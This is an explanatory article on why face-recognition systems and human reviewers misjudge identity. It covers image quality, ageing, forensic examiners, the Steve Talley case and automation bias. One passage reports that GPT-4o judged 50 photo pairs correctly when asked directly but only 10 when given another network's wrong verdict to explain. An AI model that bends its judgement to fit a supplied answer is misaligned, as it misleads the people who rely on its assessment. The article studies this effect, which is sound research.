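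Plastic surgery can change a person's features. The review *Advancement in Human Face Prediction Using DNA* notes that face-matching algorithms did worse on people who had had plastic surgery, but it gives no figures. Fillers may only smooth the skin, while reshaping the nose can also move a landmark that software uses to align the picture.

*A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* reports more encouraging results from a small hospital trial, in which an app recognised 31 of 32 inpatients, even after facial surgery. The patients' average age was five, and the one the app missed was wearing a compression bandage. With so few patients, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. The reference pictures were also recent, so the trial provides little evidence about a patient who returns to a passport counter years after an operation.

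### Pose, light, blur and coverings

When a head turns, one side of the face disappears from the picture and the distances between features shrink. Alignment can level the eyes but can't restore the hidden cheek. Schulz and colleagues isolated the effect of angle by comparing a frontal picture with others from the same session, taken by the German studio's thirteen cameras. At most 0.20% of the comparisons failed at 15 degrees, and 1.0% to 1.3% failed at 45 degrees to the side. The failure rate was 7.3% for a camera 45 degrees above the face and 17.1% for one 45 degrees below.

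Many of these failures did not involve a low score at all. Sometimes the software could not produce an embedding, which testers call a failure to acquire (FTA). The share of genuine attempts that fail for either reason is the false rejection rate (FRR):

$$\text{FRR} = \text{FTA} + (1 - \text{FTA}) \times \text{FNMR}$$

For the camera below the face, the failure-to-acquire (FTA) rate was 11.55%, and about 6.3% of the remaining pairs scored below the threshold, so the total failure rate was 0.1155 + 0.8845 × 0.063 = 0.171. In two-thirds of these failures, the software made no comparison. If the officer's screen shows "non-match" for both kinds of failure, the officer may mistake a failure to process a picture for evidence about the applicant.

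Grother advises keeping the head within 5 degrees of straight ahead, both sideways and up or down, and within 8 degrees of upright. The best algorithms can now handle much larger angles. In 2026 he placed his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. A search using a 2014 photograph of him in profile still returned the portrait first, with a high score. A test on one person can't provide an error rate, but it shows that a turned head need not prevent a match.

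Expression moves the mouth, cheeks and eyelids. The German study's perfect result does not cover these changes, because Schulz and colleagues set aside 287 recordings in which people did not keep a neutral face.

In the passport example, the small square of weights gave a sum of 480 where brightness jumped from 40 to 200. The edge of a shadow with the same two brightness values also gives 480, so the first layers respond to lighting as well as to facial features. Blur weakens real edges. If the jump is spread over five pixels (40, 80, 120, 160, 200), the largest sum falls to 3 × (160 − 80) = 240. Heavy compression also removes fine detail and can add false edges. Later layers learn to ignore many of these effects if the training collection contained similar pictures.

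A poor picture can also score high against the wrong person. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) found high scores for pairs of strangers whose pictures were very blurred and had similar backgrounds. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against the wrong person. An officer should therefore treat blur as a reason to distrust a match as well as a non-match.

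A mask or bandage hides part of the face, so the network must rely on the rest, and more strangers resemble one another in the eyes and forehead alone. Apple, in a notice that Grother quotes, warns that a mask further raises the chance that a lookalike twin or sibling can unlock a phone. Tightening the threshold to prevent this causes more legitimate users wearing masks to be rejected. Sunglasses cover the eyes, which a mask leaves visible, yet a search using Grother's picture of himself in sunglasses also found his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million people.

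The same faults matter for longer in a reference photograph, which stays in use until the passport expires. Schulz and colleagues recommend replacing reference photographs periodically for a different reason, that faces change with age. They say the decline they measured fits the European Union's renewal periods for identity cards, but the commercial algorithm's slow drift would by itself justify a much longer interval.

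### Telling a poor picture from a changed face

Software can measure many of these defects before any comparison. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that estimate head angle, blur, exposure, compression and how much of the face is covered. Some programs also give a single overall quality score, which NIST assesses using the false non-match rates of 15 recognition algorithms.

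Quality-scoring programs examine one picture at a time and don't assess whether two pictures show the same person. If one picture has a low quality score and the pair has a low similarity score, the pictures may have contained too little information for a reliable comparison. If both pictures are good and the similarity score is still low, the face has changed or the people differ, and the quality scores can't show which. For example, perfect portraits of the same girl at ten and at eighteen would both pass every quality check, even though her face had changed.

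A system can use this information to abstain, reporting "inconclusive" if either picture fails the quality check or if the similarity score falls in a band below the threshold. In the invented scores used earlier, a single threshold of 0.50 classified two of the ten same-person pairs, at 0.48 and 0.31, as different people. If the system reports "different people" only for scores below 0.30, both pairs become inconclusive, as do two pairs of strangers at 0.46 and 0.33. This removes the false non-matches but leaves four of the twenty pairs unresolved, and the false match at 0.52 remains.

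Such a rule fails when a face has changed so much that a genuine pair falls below the band, as many pairs of infant photographs would. It can also be unfair. Yang and colleagues warn that a fixed quality threshold may reject more people from some demographic groups than from others. And an impostor can exploit the rule by continuing to move in front of the camera, so that the decision passes from the network to a tired reviewer.

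Some systems adjust the similarity score for poor pictures instead. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* treats low confidence from the face detector as a sign of a poor image and reweights the scores of pairs with such images, because blurred pictures of different people can score too high. Lowering those scores prevents some false matches, but it also pushes poor pictures of the same person towards "different people" when the correct result would be "can't tell".

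### Faults outside the comparison

Sometimes the network is right to separate two photographs because the file wrongly labels them as the same person. When NIST (2019) replaced its test mugshots with a set whose identity labels were much more reliable, the measured false non-match rates fell substantially. Some of the earlier "errors" were evidently pictures of two people filed under one name. A passport office can make the same mistake by attaching a photograph to the wrong record.

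The software may also crop the picture badly. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, gave ArcFace the same photographs with a tight crop of 112 by 112 pixels and a loose one of 250 by 250 that included the background. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, ArcFace rejected 1.1% of genuine pairs with the tight crop and 67.1% with the loose one. For AdaFace, a related network, rejections rose from 0.9% to 22.7%. A change of face detector could cause a smaller rise for every customer at once, so a counter that suddenly rejects many people should check its cropping first.

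The detector can also pick the wrong face, such as that of a child on the applicant's lap or one on a poster behind her. Quality software that counts the faces in a picture can catch this. Lastly, the photographs and the network may be fine but the threshold too strict for the task, for instance because someone copied it from a search system to a passport counter.

### Checks on a disputed non-match

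An examiner can test these explanations one at a time. It is best to record the original score and set the number of attempts beforehand, because each extra attempt can raise the chance of a false match, just as loosening the threshold would. If a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of matching on each attempt, ten attempts give a chance of up to ten in a million.

The easiest check is to take a new picture, with the head straight, even light and nothing covering the face, and to look at the crop the software makes from it. If the score is now well above the threshold, the first picture was probably at fault. If the score barely changes, today's picture is unlikely to be the problem. In the German study, good studio pictures of one person gave very stable scores, so a pair far below the threshold is unlikely to pass by luck alone.

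Another reference photograph can separate ageing from the other explanations. Suppose the applicant has a driving licence with a picture taken at thirty. If that picture matches both today's and the old passport picture taken at nineteen, ageing becomes a good explanation for the original non-match, although the two matches don't prove that all three pictures show the same person. If the licence picture matches today's but not the passport's, the result is ambiguous, because the person at the appointment could be an impostor who also holds the licence. It would be more worrying if today's picture didn't match a recent one of undoubted origin, because ageing couldn't explain that.

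The old passport photograph may also match none of her other pictures, in which case the office should look for a filing error or a doctored image. Grother describes passport applicants who submit a blend of two faces, which resembles both people.

A second network helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Sony and colleagues combined AdaFace's scores with those of BLIP2, a general model for images and text. On the IJB-C benchmark, at an FMR of one in 10,000, AdaFace alone rejected 4.6% of genuine pairs and BLIP2 alone rejected 8.1%, but the combination rejected only 3.2%. On another benchmark, of higher-quality still pictures, the combination hardly helped. If a modern second network scores the pair as a strong match, as the newer algorithms did for John Lennon, the first result probably reflects a weakness of the first network. If both networks score the pair as different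 people, the evidence for two people is stronger, but not as strong as it would be if their errors were independent. Both may have been trained mostly on adult faces, for example, and so fail on the same child.

The second model should also not be given the first one's result. Sony and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, 50 same-person pairs that AdaFace had wrongly rejected. When the prompt asked only whether the pictures showed one person, GPT-4o was right about all 50. When the prompt gave AdaFace's verdict and asked for an explanation of it, GPT-4o was right about only 10. The perfect score may overstate GPT-4o's ability, because the photographs came from a well-known public collection and may have been in its training data. That would not easily explain the drop to 10, since the pictures were the same.

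If the system displays the score, it is easy to check how far it falls below the threshold. Two photographs that score 0.48 against a threshold of 0.50 are more alike than those of almost any two strangers, and a better picture might raise the score above the threshold. A score near zero is typical of strangers. It would need a serious explanation, such as major surgery, a misfiled photograph or a second person, if it came from two good pictures of an adult taken a year apart, but would be much less surprising if the pictures showed a baby and a schoolchild. The score should therefore be compared with those of other pairs known to show the same person, with the same age, gap and picture quality. NIST plots such scores for mugshots taken up to eighteen years apart, which is four years short of the applicant's gap.

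## How well can people judge identity from photographs, and when do they know?

People are far better at recognising faces they already know than at comparing photographs of strangers. With strangers, they make many mistakes and hear about few of them. If a passport officer who has never seen an applicant before and a colleague who went to school with her both think two photographs show the same woman, the colleague's opinion deserves much more weight.

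### Strangers' faces and familiar ones

Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, tested how familiarity affects people's ability to sort photographs by identity. They downloaded 20 roughly frontal, unobstructed photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities and printed them in greyscale. They then asked people to sort the 40 shuffled cards into one pile per person, without telling them how many people there were. Twenty British students who knew neither woman made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5, instead of two. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both faces made a median of two piles, and almost all sorted the cards perfectly.

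The British students almost always erred by splitting each woman into several people. On average, each student put the two women in the same pile less than once. Suppose a student divides one woman's 20 pictures into four equal piles. Only 40 of the 190 possible pairs end up together, so the student has in effect judged the other 150 (79%) to show different people. This is the human equivalent of a false non-match. Lighting, expression and the camera make pictures of one face vary more than people expect.

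Andrews, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) repeated the task and also tried telling people how many identities the pack contained. People who know there are only two often sort the cards perfectly, even when both faces are new to them. So the photographs contain enough information, and the students went wrong mostly by accepting too little variation in one face, much like a network with its threshold set too high. When Caucasian and East Asian participants sorted photographs, both groups saw more identities among faces of the other race than among faces of their own.

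Familiarity seems to work by widening the range of pictures that a viewer accepts. In another experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, students rated the likeness of 480 photographs of 40 British celebrities. Celebrities known to more students got higher ratings from those students, with a correlation of 0.95. Photographs that met passport rules were rated slightly lower than the others, at 3.92 against 4.23 on a seven-point scale. The officer therefore works from photographs that, if anything, resemble their owners a little less than ordinary snapshots do.

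### Error rates for untrained people and passport officers

Most research on strangers' faces uses pairs of photographs instead of piles. The best-known test is the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Burton, White and McNeill published in 2010. Its two photographs of each person were taken on the same day with different cameras. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), 300 untrained people averaged 89.9% on the full version, where guessing would give 50%. The average on a shorter, harder version with 40 pairs was 81.3%. On the later Kent Face Matching Test, where pose, lighting and expression can vary, the average was 66%.

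In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office who had done the job for eight and a half years on average. In the first test, 34 students walked up to the officers' desks and presented numbered cards. Each card brought up a photograph on the officer's laptop, either of the student, taken a few days earlier, or of another student who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to accept or reject it. Two years later, the researchers collected new photographs of the same students and asked officers to compare them with the old ones and with the students' current identity documents. A group of untrained students also took this second test and did about as well as the officers, so the table gives a combined result for both groups.

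| Who was tested | What they compared | Same-person pairs wrongly rejected | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 untrained people | Two photographs from one day (Glasgow, full version) | 8% | 12% |
| 60 untrained people | Two photographs under varying conditions (Kent) | 34% | 34% |
| 30 passport officers | A person and a photograph a few days old | 6% | 14% |
| 27 passport officers and 38 students | A new photograph and an older one or an identity document | 29% | 11% |

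When comparing a live applicant with a recent picture, the officers more often accepted an impostor than rejected the rightful owner. The reverse was true with an older picture. They rejected rightful owners with older pictures far more often than the networks in NIST's tests reject two good portraits of the same person, but the rates can't be compared directly because the tests used different photographs and allowed very different numbers of false matches.

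Officers with more years in the job did not score higher on any of the three tests that White and colleagues ran. On the short Glasgow test, the officers as a group averaged 79.2%, slightly below the general public. The researchers suggest that officers have little chance to improve because they rarely learn whether a decision was right. Some officers made no errors while others scored below 70%, and an officer can't tell from seniority alone which group they belong to.

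Checking a network's search results is harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes a test in which people looked at real passport photographs and decided whether any face in a list of candidates showed the applicant. Untrained people got more than half of the lists wrong. Passport staff who checked about 60 lists a day did no better. The software had picked the most similar faces from a large collection, so these strangers looked much more alike than the students in Sydney. Each impostor in the Sydney test came from a group of only 17 people of the same sex.

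### How an examiner compares two faces

Forensic examiners can take hours or even days over a single comparison, while untrained people usually decide within seconds, according to Claydon, Fysh and colleagues (2022) in *Facial comparison behaviour of forensic facial examiners*. Examiners usually work in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

In the analysis, the examiner studies each photograph separately to see what it can show. For the passport applicant, the examiner asks whether the line through her left eyebrow is a scar or a shadow. Video compression can erase real moles and create false ones, as The Intercept's *How a Facial Recognition Mismatch Can Ruin Your Life* (2016) explains. Grant Fredericks, a video analyst who has taught FBI examiners, counts a mole only if it appears in several frames and moves with the body. Two still photographs don't allow that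 check, but a third picture of the applicant would help.

The examiner then compares the faces part by part, including the ears, the hairline and any marks on the skin, and notes both similarities and differences. Claydon and colleagues cite evidence that examiners make better use of scars and blemishes than untrained people do. A difference doesn't prove that the faces belong to different people if something else can explain it. Twenty-two years of ageing can explain a softer jaw, but can't easily explain an ear of a different shape.

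Evaluation is the weak point. To judge how strongly a shared scar supports a match, the examiner needs to know how often two different women of similar appearance would both have one in that place. Nobody has such figures for most facial features. The Intercept reports that an FBI training slide therefore described conclusions as "ultimately opinion-based", and no fixed number of similarities makes a match. One standard scale for these opinions runs from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to 5 (extremely strong support for the same person), with 0 for "inconclusive".

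Finally, a second examiner reviews the work. This catches more errors if the second examiner reaches a conclusion before seeing the first one's. Otherwise, the second examiner may end up checking only whether the report sounds reasonable.

An examiner's written reasons are useful even when the conclusion is wrong, because another person can check them. If an examiner relies on the eyebrow scar, a colleague can enlarge the picture and dispute it. In the Royal Society's interview *Face identification by forensic experts* (2015), researchers who study examiners contrast this deliberate method with the automatic way people recognise someone they know. The officer's colleague may be unable to say how she recognised her old schoolmate, and this doesn't count against her.

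### The 2015 test of forensic examiners

Until 2015 there was little good evidence that examiners were any better than other people at judging identity from photographs. In *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*, White, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested 27 examiners at a meeting of an international working group on facial identification, held at the FBI academy in Virginia. They also tested 14 attendees who did not compare faces for a living (the controls) and 32 students in Sydney.

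The main test had 84 upright pairs of photographs, half of the same person and half of two different people. The researchers chose pairs that were difficult for both algorithms and untrained people. All participants saw each pair for 2 seconds and then, about an hour later, for 30 seconds. They answered on a five-point scale from "sure they are the same person" to "sure they are different people".

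The researchers scored the answers with a measure called AUC. It is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair closer to "same" than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with a tie counting as half. A judge who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. AUC is useful because a cautious judge and a bold one get the same score if they rank the pairs in the same order.

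With 30 seconds, a single examiner averaged 0.936. Reaching about the same level required averaging the answers of two controls (0.946) or four students (0.942). Examiners misjudged about 7% of the pairs. Identity Week's *Study humans still trump machines on face recognition* quotes White's team as saying that students misjudged about 15%. On 84 pairs, that is about 6 mistakes for examiners and 13 for students.

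With 2 seconds, examiners still beat the students but not the controls. They gained more from the extra time than the other groups did, and turning the faces upside down hurt their performance less than it hurt the students'. Both results are consistent with examiners relying on details rather than an overall impression.

The researchers also gave everyone 40 pairs for which the leading algorithms of the time had scored every same-person pair lower than every different-person pair. These pictures showed part of the body as well as the face. Examiners, controls and students all did much better than chance, and examiners did not clearly beat controls. A person without any special skill with faces can therefore be right when a network is wrong, by using information about build or posture that the network never received.

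It is unclear how much of the examiners' lead comes from their training. They may have tried harder than students who were earning course credits. *Solving the Border Control Problem* raises this objection about student control groups in general. White and colleagues accept that motivation probably differed, but point out that passport officers also have good reason to do well and don't. The lead over controls was also modest. When the researchers repeatedly paired a random examiner with a random control, the examiner scored higher in only 62% of the pairs.

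The test was harder than casework in some ways, because examiners had no software tools, little time and no way to set a pair aside as unsuitable. But the photographs made it easier. UNSW's *Study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015), a statement from White's university, notes that they were sharp, well lit and frontal, which surveillance pictures often are not. The 7% error rate therefore can't be applied to a blurred frame from a bank camera.

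Averaging several people's answers improved accuracy in every group. The mean answers of about eight examiners scored 0.997, and those of eight students scored 0.973, well above a single examiner. NIST's *Study Reveals Forensic Facial Examiners Can Be Near Perfect* bases its headline on the 0.997 figure, which describes a panel of examiners who answered separately, whereas a court or passport office usually hears from one or two.

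### Later tests, natural ability and training

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes sets laboratories a more realistic test every year. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared the 2018 results with those of other groups. Participants had 20 difficult comparisons, 13 of the same person and 7 of different people. Examiners had two months and could use their normal tools.

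The researchers also recruited super-recognisers, the few people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. They screened 1,600 people and invited those who scored far above average on three tests, which yielded 24 participants. They added another 13 from other sources.

| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| 106 novices | 0.762 |
| 37 super-recognisers | 0.880 |
| 16 examiners working alone | 0.910 |
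| 19 laboratories, each giving a team's answer | 0.974 |

The gap between super-recognisers and single examiners is too small to mean much with 20 comparisons, but the two groups differed clearly in other ways. Examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognisers needed about 3. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time and super-recognisers almost never did. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person, an error no examiner made.

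The last result is encouraging, but it rests on 16 examiners judging 7 different-person pairs, or 112 judgements. Even if these were independent, a true error rate of up to about 2.7% could produce no errors. Inconclusive answers also make error rates harder to interpret, since an examiner who declines to decide on every difficult pair will make few mistakes. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a critique of such tests in firearms examination, describes one in which almost half the answers were inconclusive and nobody had specified when an inconclusive answer counted as an error.

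Not every study finds that examiners are better. Claydon and colleagues gave 20 pairs from the Kent test to five examiners from one British organisation, eight fingerprint analysts and 30 students, and tracked their eye movements. The examiners did not consistently beat the other groups, and they looked at the faces in much the same way. A study of only five examiners, one of whom had six months' experience, can't overturn the larger studies, but it is a reminder that working as an examiner does not guarantee skill at matching faces.

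Larger tests are hard to build. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) explains that European laboratories don't have enough pictures of people whose identities are known, because they can't share images from real cases. Computer-generated faces could be used instead, but in a first trial with 40 items, stray text or odd accessories could reveal the answer.

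It is also unclear what training adds. Almost all of the Sydney passport officers had taken a short course in the examiners' own method, which is to "break the face into parts and compare each segment", but the course did not help them. Megreya (2018) nevertheless considers this method a possible source of examiners' skill. Examiners also get long mentoring and feedback on their mistakes, and they have time to use what they learned. Some of their skill may also be general. *Jack of all trades, master of one* tested 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners, and each group did best in its own field but also beat novices in the others. Researchers would have to follow recruits from their first day to separate the effects of training from those of talent. Until someone does, an agency that wants better reviewers quickly would probably gain more from hiring applicants who score well on tests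 than from training.

### What "the examiner knows otherwise" can mean

A person who overrides a network often claims to know who is in the picture. To know this, they need a reason that would probably have led them to a different answer if the pictures had shown somebody else. Being sure is not enough, as the super-recognisers' confident errors show, and neither is turning out to be right. In practice, people rely on four kinds of reason, which differ greatly in strength.

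An impression of likeness is the weakest evidence. In both of the Sydney tests that used the students' photographs, people said "same person" about 6.7 times as often when that was true as when it was false (94% against 14%, and 70.9% against 10.6%). Such an impression is some evidence of identity, but it is weaker when an impostor has chosen a close lookalike.

A structured comparison by an examiner is better, especially if the photographs are good and a second examiner works separately. It fails when the photographs lack detail, and its strength depends on guesses about how rare a feature is. The officer who noticed the scar has started one but has not yet looked for differences as carefully.

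Long acquaintance can help even more. The Dutch volunteers sorted almost perfectly the same photographs that every British student had failed to sort correctly. Familiarity helps less when people get only a poor view. *A descriptive study on misidentifications of a person as a familiar person* collected everyday cases in which people took a stranger for someone they knew. Of 121 people asked, 120 had done this, and a few had mistaken strangers for family members. It also matters when the two people knew each other. If the colleague knew the applicant at school and has not seen her since, she can vouch for the old photograph but has to recognise a 41-year-old from memories of a teenager. If they have met every year, she has watched the face change. The colleague can also ask about a teacher or a school trip, which tests identity without relying on the face.

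The strongest evidence of identity is independent of the face, such as fingerprints, DNA or a continuous record of where someone was. Twins, bad lighting and ageing can mislead the network, the examiner and the old friend all at once, but they don't affect fingerprints. DNA is less helpful with identical twins, who share nearly all of it. This evidence still has to be linked to the photographs. A fingerprint taken today helps the officer only if someone took the applicant's prints when she was 19 and filed them with that picture. A birth certificate is much weaker evidence because an impostor can carry someone else's.

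### Steve Talley and the two bank robberies

The case of Steve Talley, a financial adviser in Denver, shows how badly the weaker grounds can fail. Two banks there were robbed in 2014, one on 14 May and the other on 5 September. Nobody used a face-matching network to identify him. The following account draws on The Intercept and on the allegations set out in *Talley v. USA* (2017), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado on his later lawsuit.

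After police published pictures of the September robber, callers suggested Talley. A detective told Talley's estranged ex-wife why he had come and showed her the surveillance photographs, and she identified Talley as the robber in both cases. After the detective pointed to Talley's picture in a set of six and told a bank teller he was the suspect, she picked him out with 85% certainty. Talley's roommate recognised his face, his slouch and his hat, and later said he had "no doubt". Police broke Talley's sternum while arresting him, and he spent nearly two months in jail.

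The ex-wife had known Talley's face for years, and she was wrong about the May robbery. His employer's time sheet and recorded phone calls put him at his desk at the time. It mattered that these records were continuous, because the one call The Intercept describes, recorded at 11:12, would have left him time to drive the nine miles from his office to the bank before the robbery, which the court puts at 11:57. Police also had a fingerprint that they believed the robber had left, and it was not Talley's. Many people leave fingerprints in a bank, so this alone did not clear him, but it should have counted for more than a likeness in a blurred picture. Prosecutors dropped the charges in November 2014.

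The detective then asked the FBI to compare Talley with the September robber. Its examiner listed matching features, including the chin, the left ear and some moles, and concluded that the robber "appears to be" Talley. In a second report, the FBI found that the May robber was not Talley. Police arrested Talley again in December 2015, this time only for the September robbery. The warrant application cited the first FBI report but left out the second, which contradicted the ex-wife's identification.

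This was a structured comparison by a trained person, and it failed in predictable ways. The robber wore a cap and sunglasses, and the camera filmed him from above. Talley had distinctive moles on his right cheek that the pictures did not show. The detective attributed this to low resolution, which is possible, but pictures that poor would also be weak evidence that a mole was present. George Reis, an experienced examiner whom The Intercept consulted, criticised the FBI's chart for not marking the features it relied on.

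At a hearing in January 2016, the teller looked at Talley's hands, did not see the marks she remembered, and told the court that he was not the robber. Another witness placed him at a church food bank. The FBI then estimated from the photographs that the September robber was three inches shorter than Talley. Prosecutors dropped the case that April. The evidence that cleared him is somewhat less complete for September than for May, because no time-stamped record covers the September morning, but the height difference is hard to explain if he was the robber.

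By the end, the callers, the ex-wife, the roommate, the teller and an FBI examiner had all pointed to the same man. Almost all of them were responding to the same few pictures, and several already knew whom the police suspected, so they were not truly separate witnesses. The passport officer can avoid part of this problem by asking the colleague who the woman at the counter is before mentioning a name, the scar or the result on the screen.

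## How does seeing the network's answer change a person's judgement?

The officer can keep the result from the colleague, but has already seen it on the screen. Psychologists have tested how seeing a computer's answer affects a person's judgement. In a typical experiment, people compare pairs of unfamiliar faces while a label shows the computer's answer, which the researchers sometimes make wrong on purpose.

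An officer who accepts a wrong "different people" result turns away a genuine applicant, while one who overrules a correct result gives a passport to an impostor. Researchers call the tendency behind the first mistake automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer despite evidence that should have led them to reject it. Counting the two mistakes separately is useful because anything that makes people trust the system more tends to make the first more common and the second less common.

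### Labels that move a person's threshold

In one of the earliest studies, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), volunteers compared pairs of faces that already carried a label on the screen. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest, according to *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022). In all three experiments, people did worse on the wrongly labelled pairs. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed the labels even when told to ignore them. An officer who tries to ignore the network's answer may therefore still be influenced by it.

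Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this explanation with 376 volunteers in Maryland, 33 of whom they later excluded for misjudging pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs in a paper booklet, using a seven-point scale from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, each pair was labelled "same person" in half of the booklets and "different people" in the other half. The table counts an answer as "same" if the volunteer was at least somewhat certain.

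| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Distracted people would confuse the two kinds of pair more often. Biased people would tell them apart as well as before but would demand more or less resemblance before answering "same", much like a network with a new threshold. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs judged "same" and *F* the share of different-person pairs judged "same", and let *z* convert a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

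$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The sensitivity *d′* measures how well people distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and the criterion *c* rises as they become more reluctant to answer "same". With the "same person" label, *z*(0.72) is 0.58 and *z*(0.25) is −0.67, so *d′* is 1.25 and *c* is about 0.05. With the "different people" label, *z*(0.66) is 0.41 and *z*(0.17) is −0.95, so *d′* is 1.36 and *c* is 0.27. The difference in *d′* is within the margin of error, but the difference in *c* is not. The labels clearly affected how much resemblance people required before answering "same", but had little or no effect on how well they could compare the faces.

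Seeing the network's answer moved the average rating by only 0.39 of a step on the scale. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step, which is true of the cut-offs near the middle. A shift of this size matters mainly to someone who was unsure to begin with.

Half of the labelled booklets attributed the answers to a human reviewer instead of a computer. More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet the two sources swayed them almost equally. Hearing the officer's own opinion would probably influence the colleague just as much as hearing the system's result.

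### People with the system, and the system alone

The labels in these two studies were wrong far more often than a good network would be, and the researchers did not base them on a real network's answers. Carragher and Hancock came closer to real conditions by starting with a real network. It judged all 168 of their pairs correctly, so they had to add errors, which in most of their experiments they assigned to the pairs with scores closest to the threshold. The pairs came from the test that White and colleagues gave to forensic examiners in 2015.

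Adults in Britain, recruited online, judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. Control groups did both halves without help, and their accuracy hardly changed.

| System's accuracy | What was special about the system | People alone | The same people with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | – | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Score on display | 76.2% | 86.6% |
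| 92.9% | – | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Wrong on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | – | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy not stated | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The accurate systems helped in every version, but people who used them always did worse than the system alone. In the first row, an accuracy of 83.5% means about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the system made only two. Even if everyone had accepted both of the system's mistakes, the average person must also have overruled about 12 of its correct answers, despite knowing that it was 97.6% accurate.

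People did not reliably catch the system's errors either. In one version, Carragher and Hancock made the system wrong only on pairs that between 89% and 99% of unaided people had judged correctly. Accuracy on those pairs fell when people saw the wrong label, although the researchers had expected people to correct the errors and outperform the system. Accuracy fell further on hard pairs, but the drop on easy pairs matters because people are often asked to check the system in order to catch mistakes that are obvious to them.

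A 2024 follow-up tested 160 people on 40 pairs of faces, using a system that was right about 38 of them. With the system's help, people's average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's 95%. They made about 3.5 mistakes each, about 0.9 by accepting the system's errors and 2.6 by overruling its correct answers. They accepted about 44% of its wrong answers and overruled only about 7% of its right ones. Most of their mistakes still came from overruling, because the system was right 19 times as often as it was wrong.

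Before using the system, 130 of the 160 participants said they trusted it to help them. Their accuracy rose by a median of 10 percentage points with its help, against 6.25 for the other 30. But when the system was wrong, the trusting group judged 53% of the pairs correctly, against about 67% for the others. Without the system's answer, both groups had been right about 78% of the time on such pairs. Fifteen people made no mistakes with the system's help, so it is possible to use its right answers and reject its wrong ones. These fifteen had also been somewhat better than average at matching faces without it.

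### When the wrong answer is "different"

These totals combine wrong "different" labels with wrong "same" labels, but the passport case concerns only the first kind. In the Maryland study, a wrong "different people" label lowered volunteers' accuracy on same-person pairs from 70% to 66%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A wrong "same person" label lowered their accuracy on different-person pairs from 81% to 75%.

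Carragher and Hancock found larger effects of both labels. In their first experiment, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on same-person pairs wrongly labelled "different" and by about 12 points on different-person pairs wrongly labelled "same", after allowing for changes in the control group. Each figure comes from only two pairs of photographs, and accuracy rose slightly on one of the same-person pairs despite the wrong label.

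Correct labels raised accuracy on same-person pairs by about 12 points more than in the control group, compared with about 6 for different-person pairs. Unaided, people in the study leaned towards answering "different", as the British students did when they sorted one woman's photographs into several piles. An accurate network can therefore correct this tendency, but a network that wrongly answers "different" reinforces it.

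*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) comes closest to the officer's situation, because its participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's suggestion. The researchers recruited 320 people in five European countries. Each person judged whether the two pictures in a pair showed the same person, answering "no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes" for 30 pairs. After each answer, they saw the machine's suggestion and score and could change their answer. To vary the machine's accuracy, the researchers reversed a good system's scores on some of the pairs. They also used two sets of pairs, a normal one and a harder one on which earlier raters had been close to "not sure".

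| Machine's accuracy | Normal pairs: first answer → final answer | Hard pairs: first answer → final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 67% → 67% | 57% → 57% |
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

In each set, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person. A machine that is wrong 95% of the time must therefore have suggested "different" for at least 22 of those 24. On the hard pairs, people who used this machine went from about 16 correct answers to about 11. Most of the correct answers they lost were probably on same-person pairs, although Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues do not report the two kinds of pair separately. On the normal pairs, people mostly kept their answers and got only about one fewer right.

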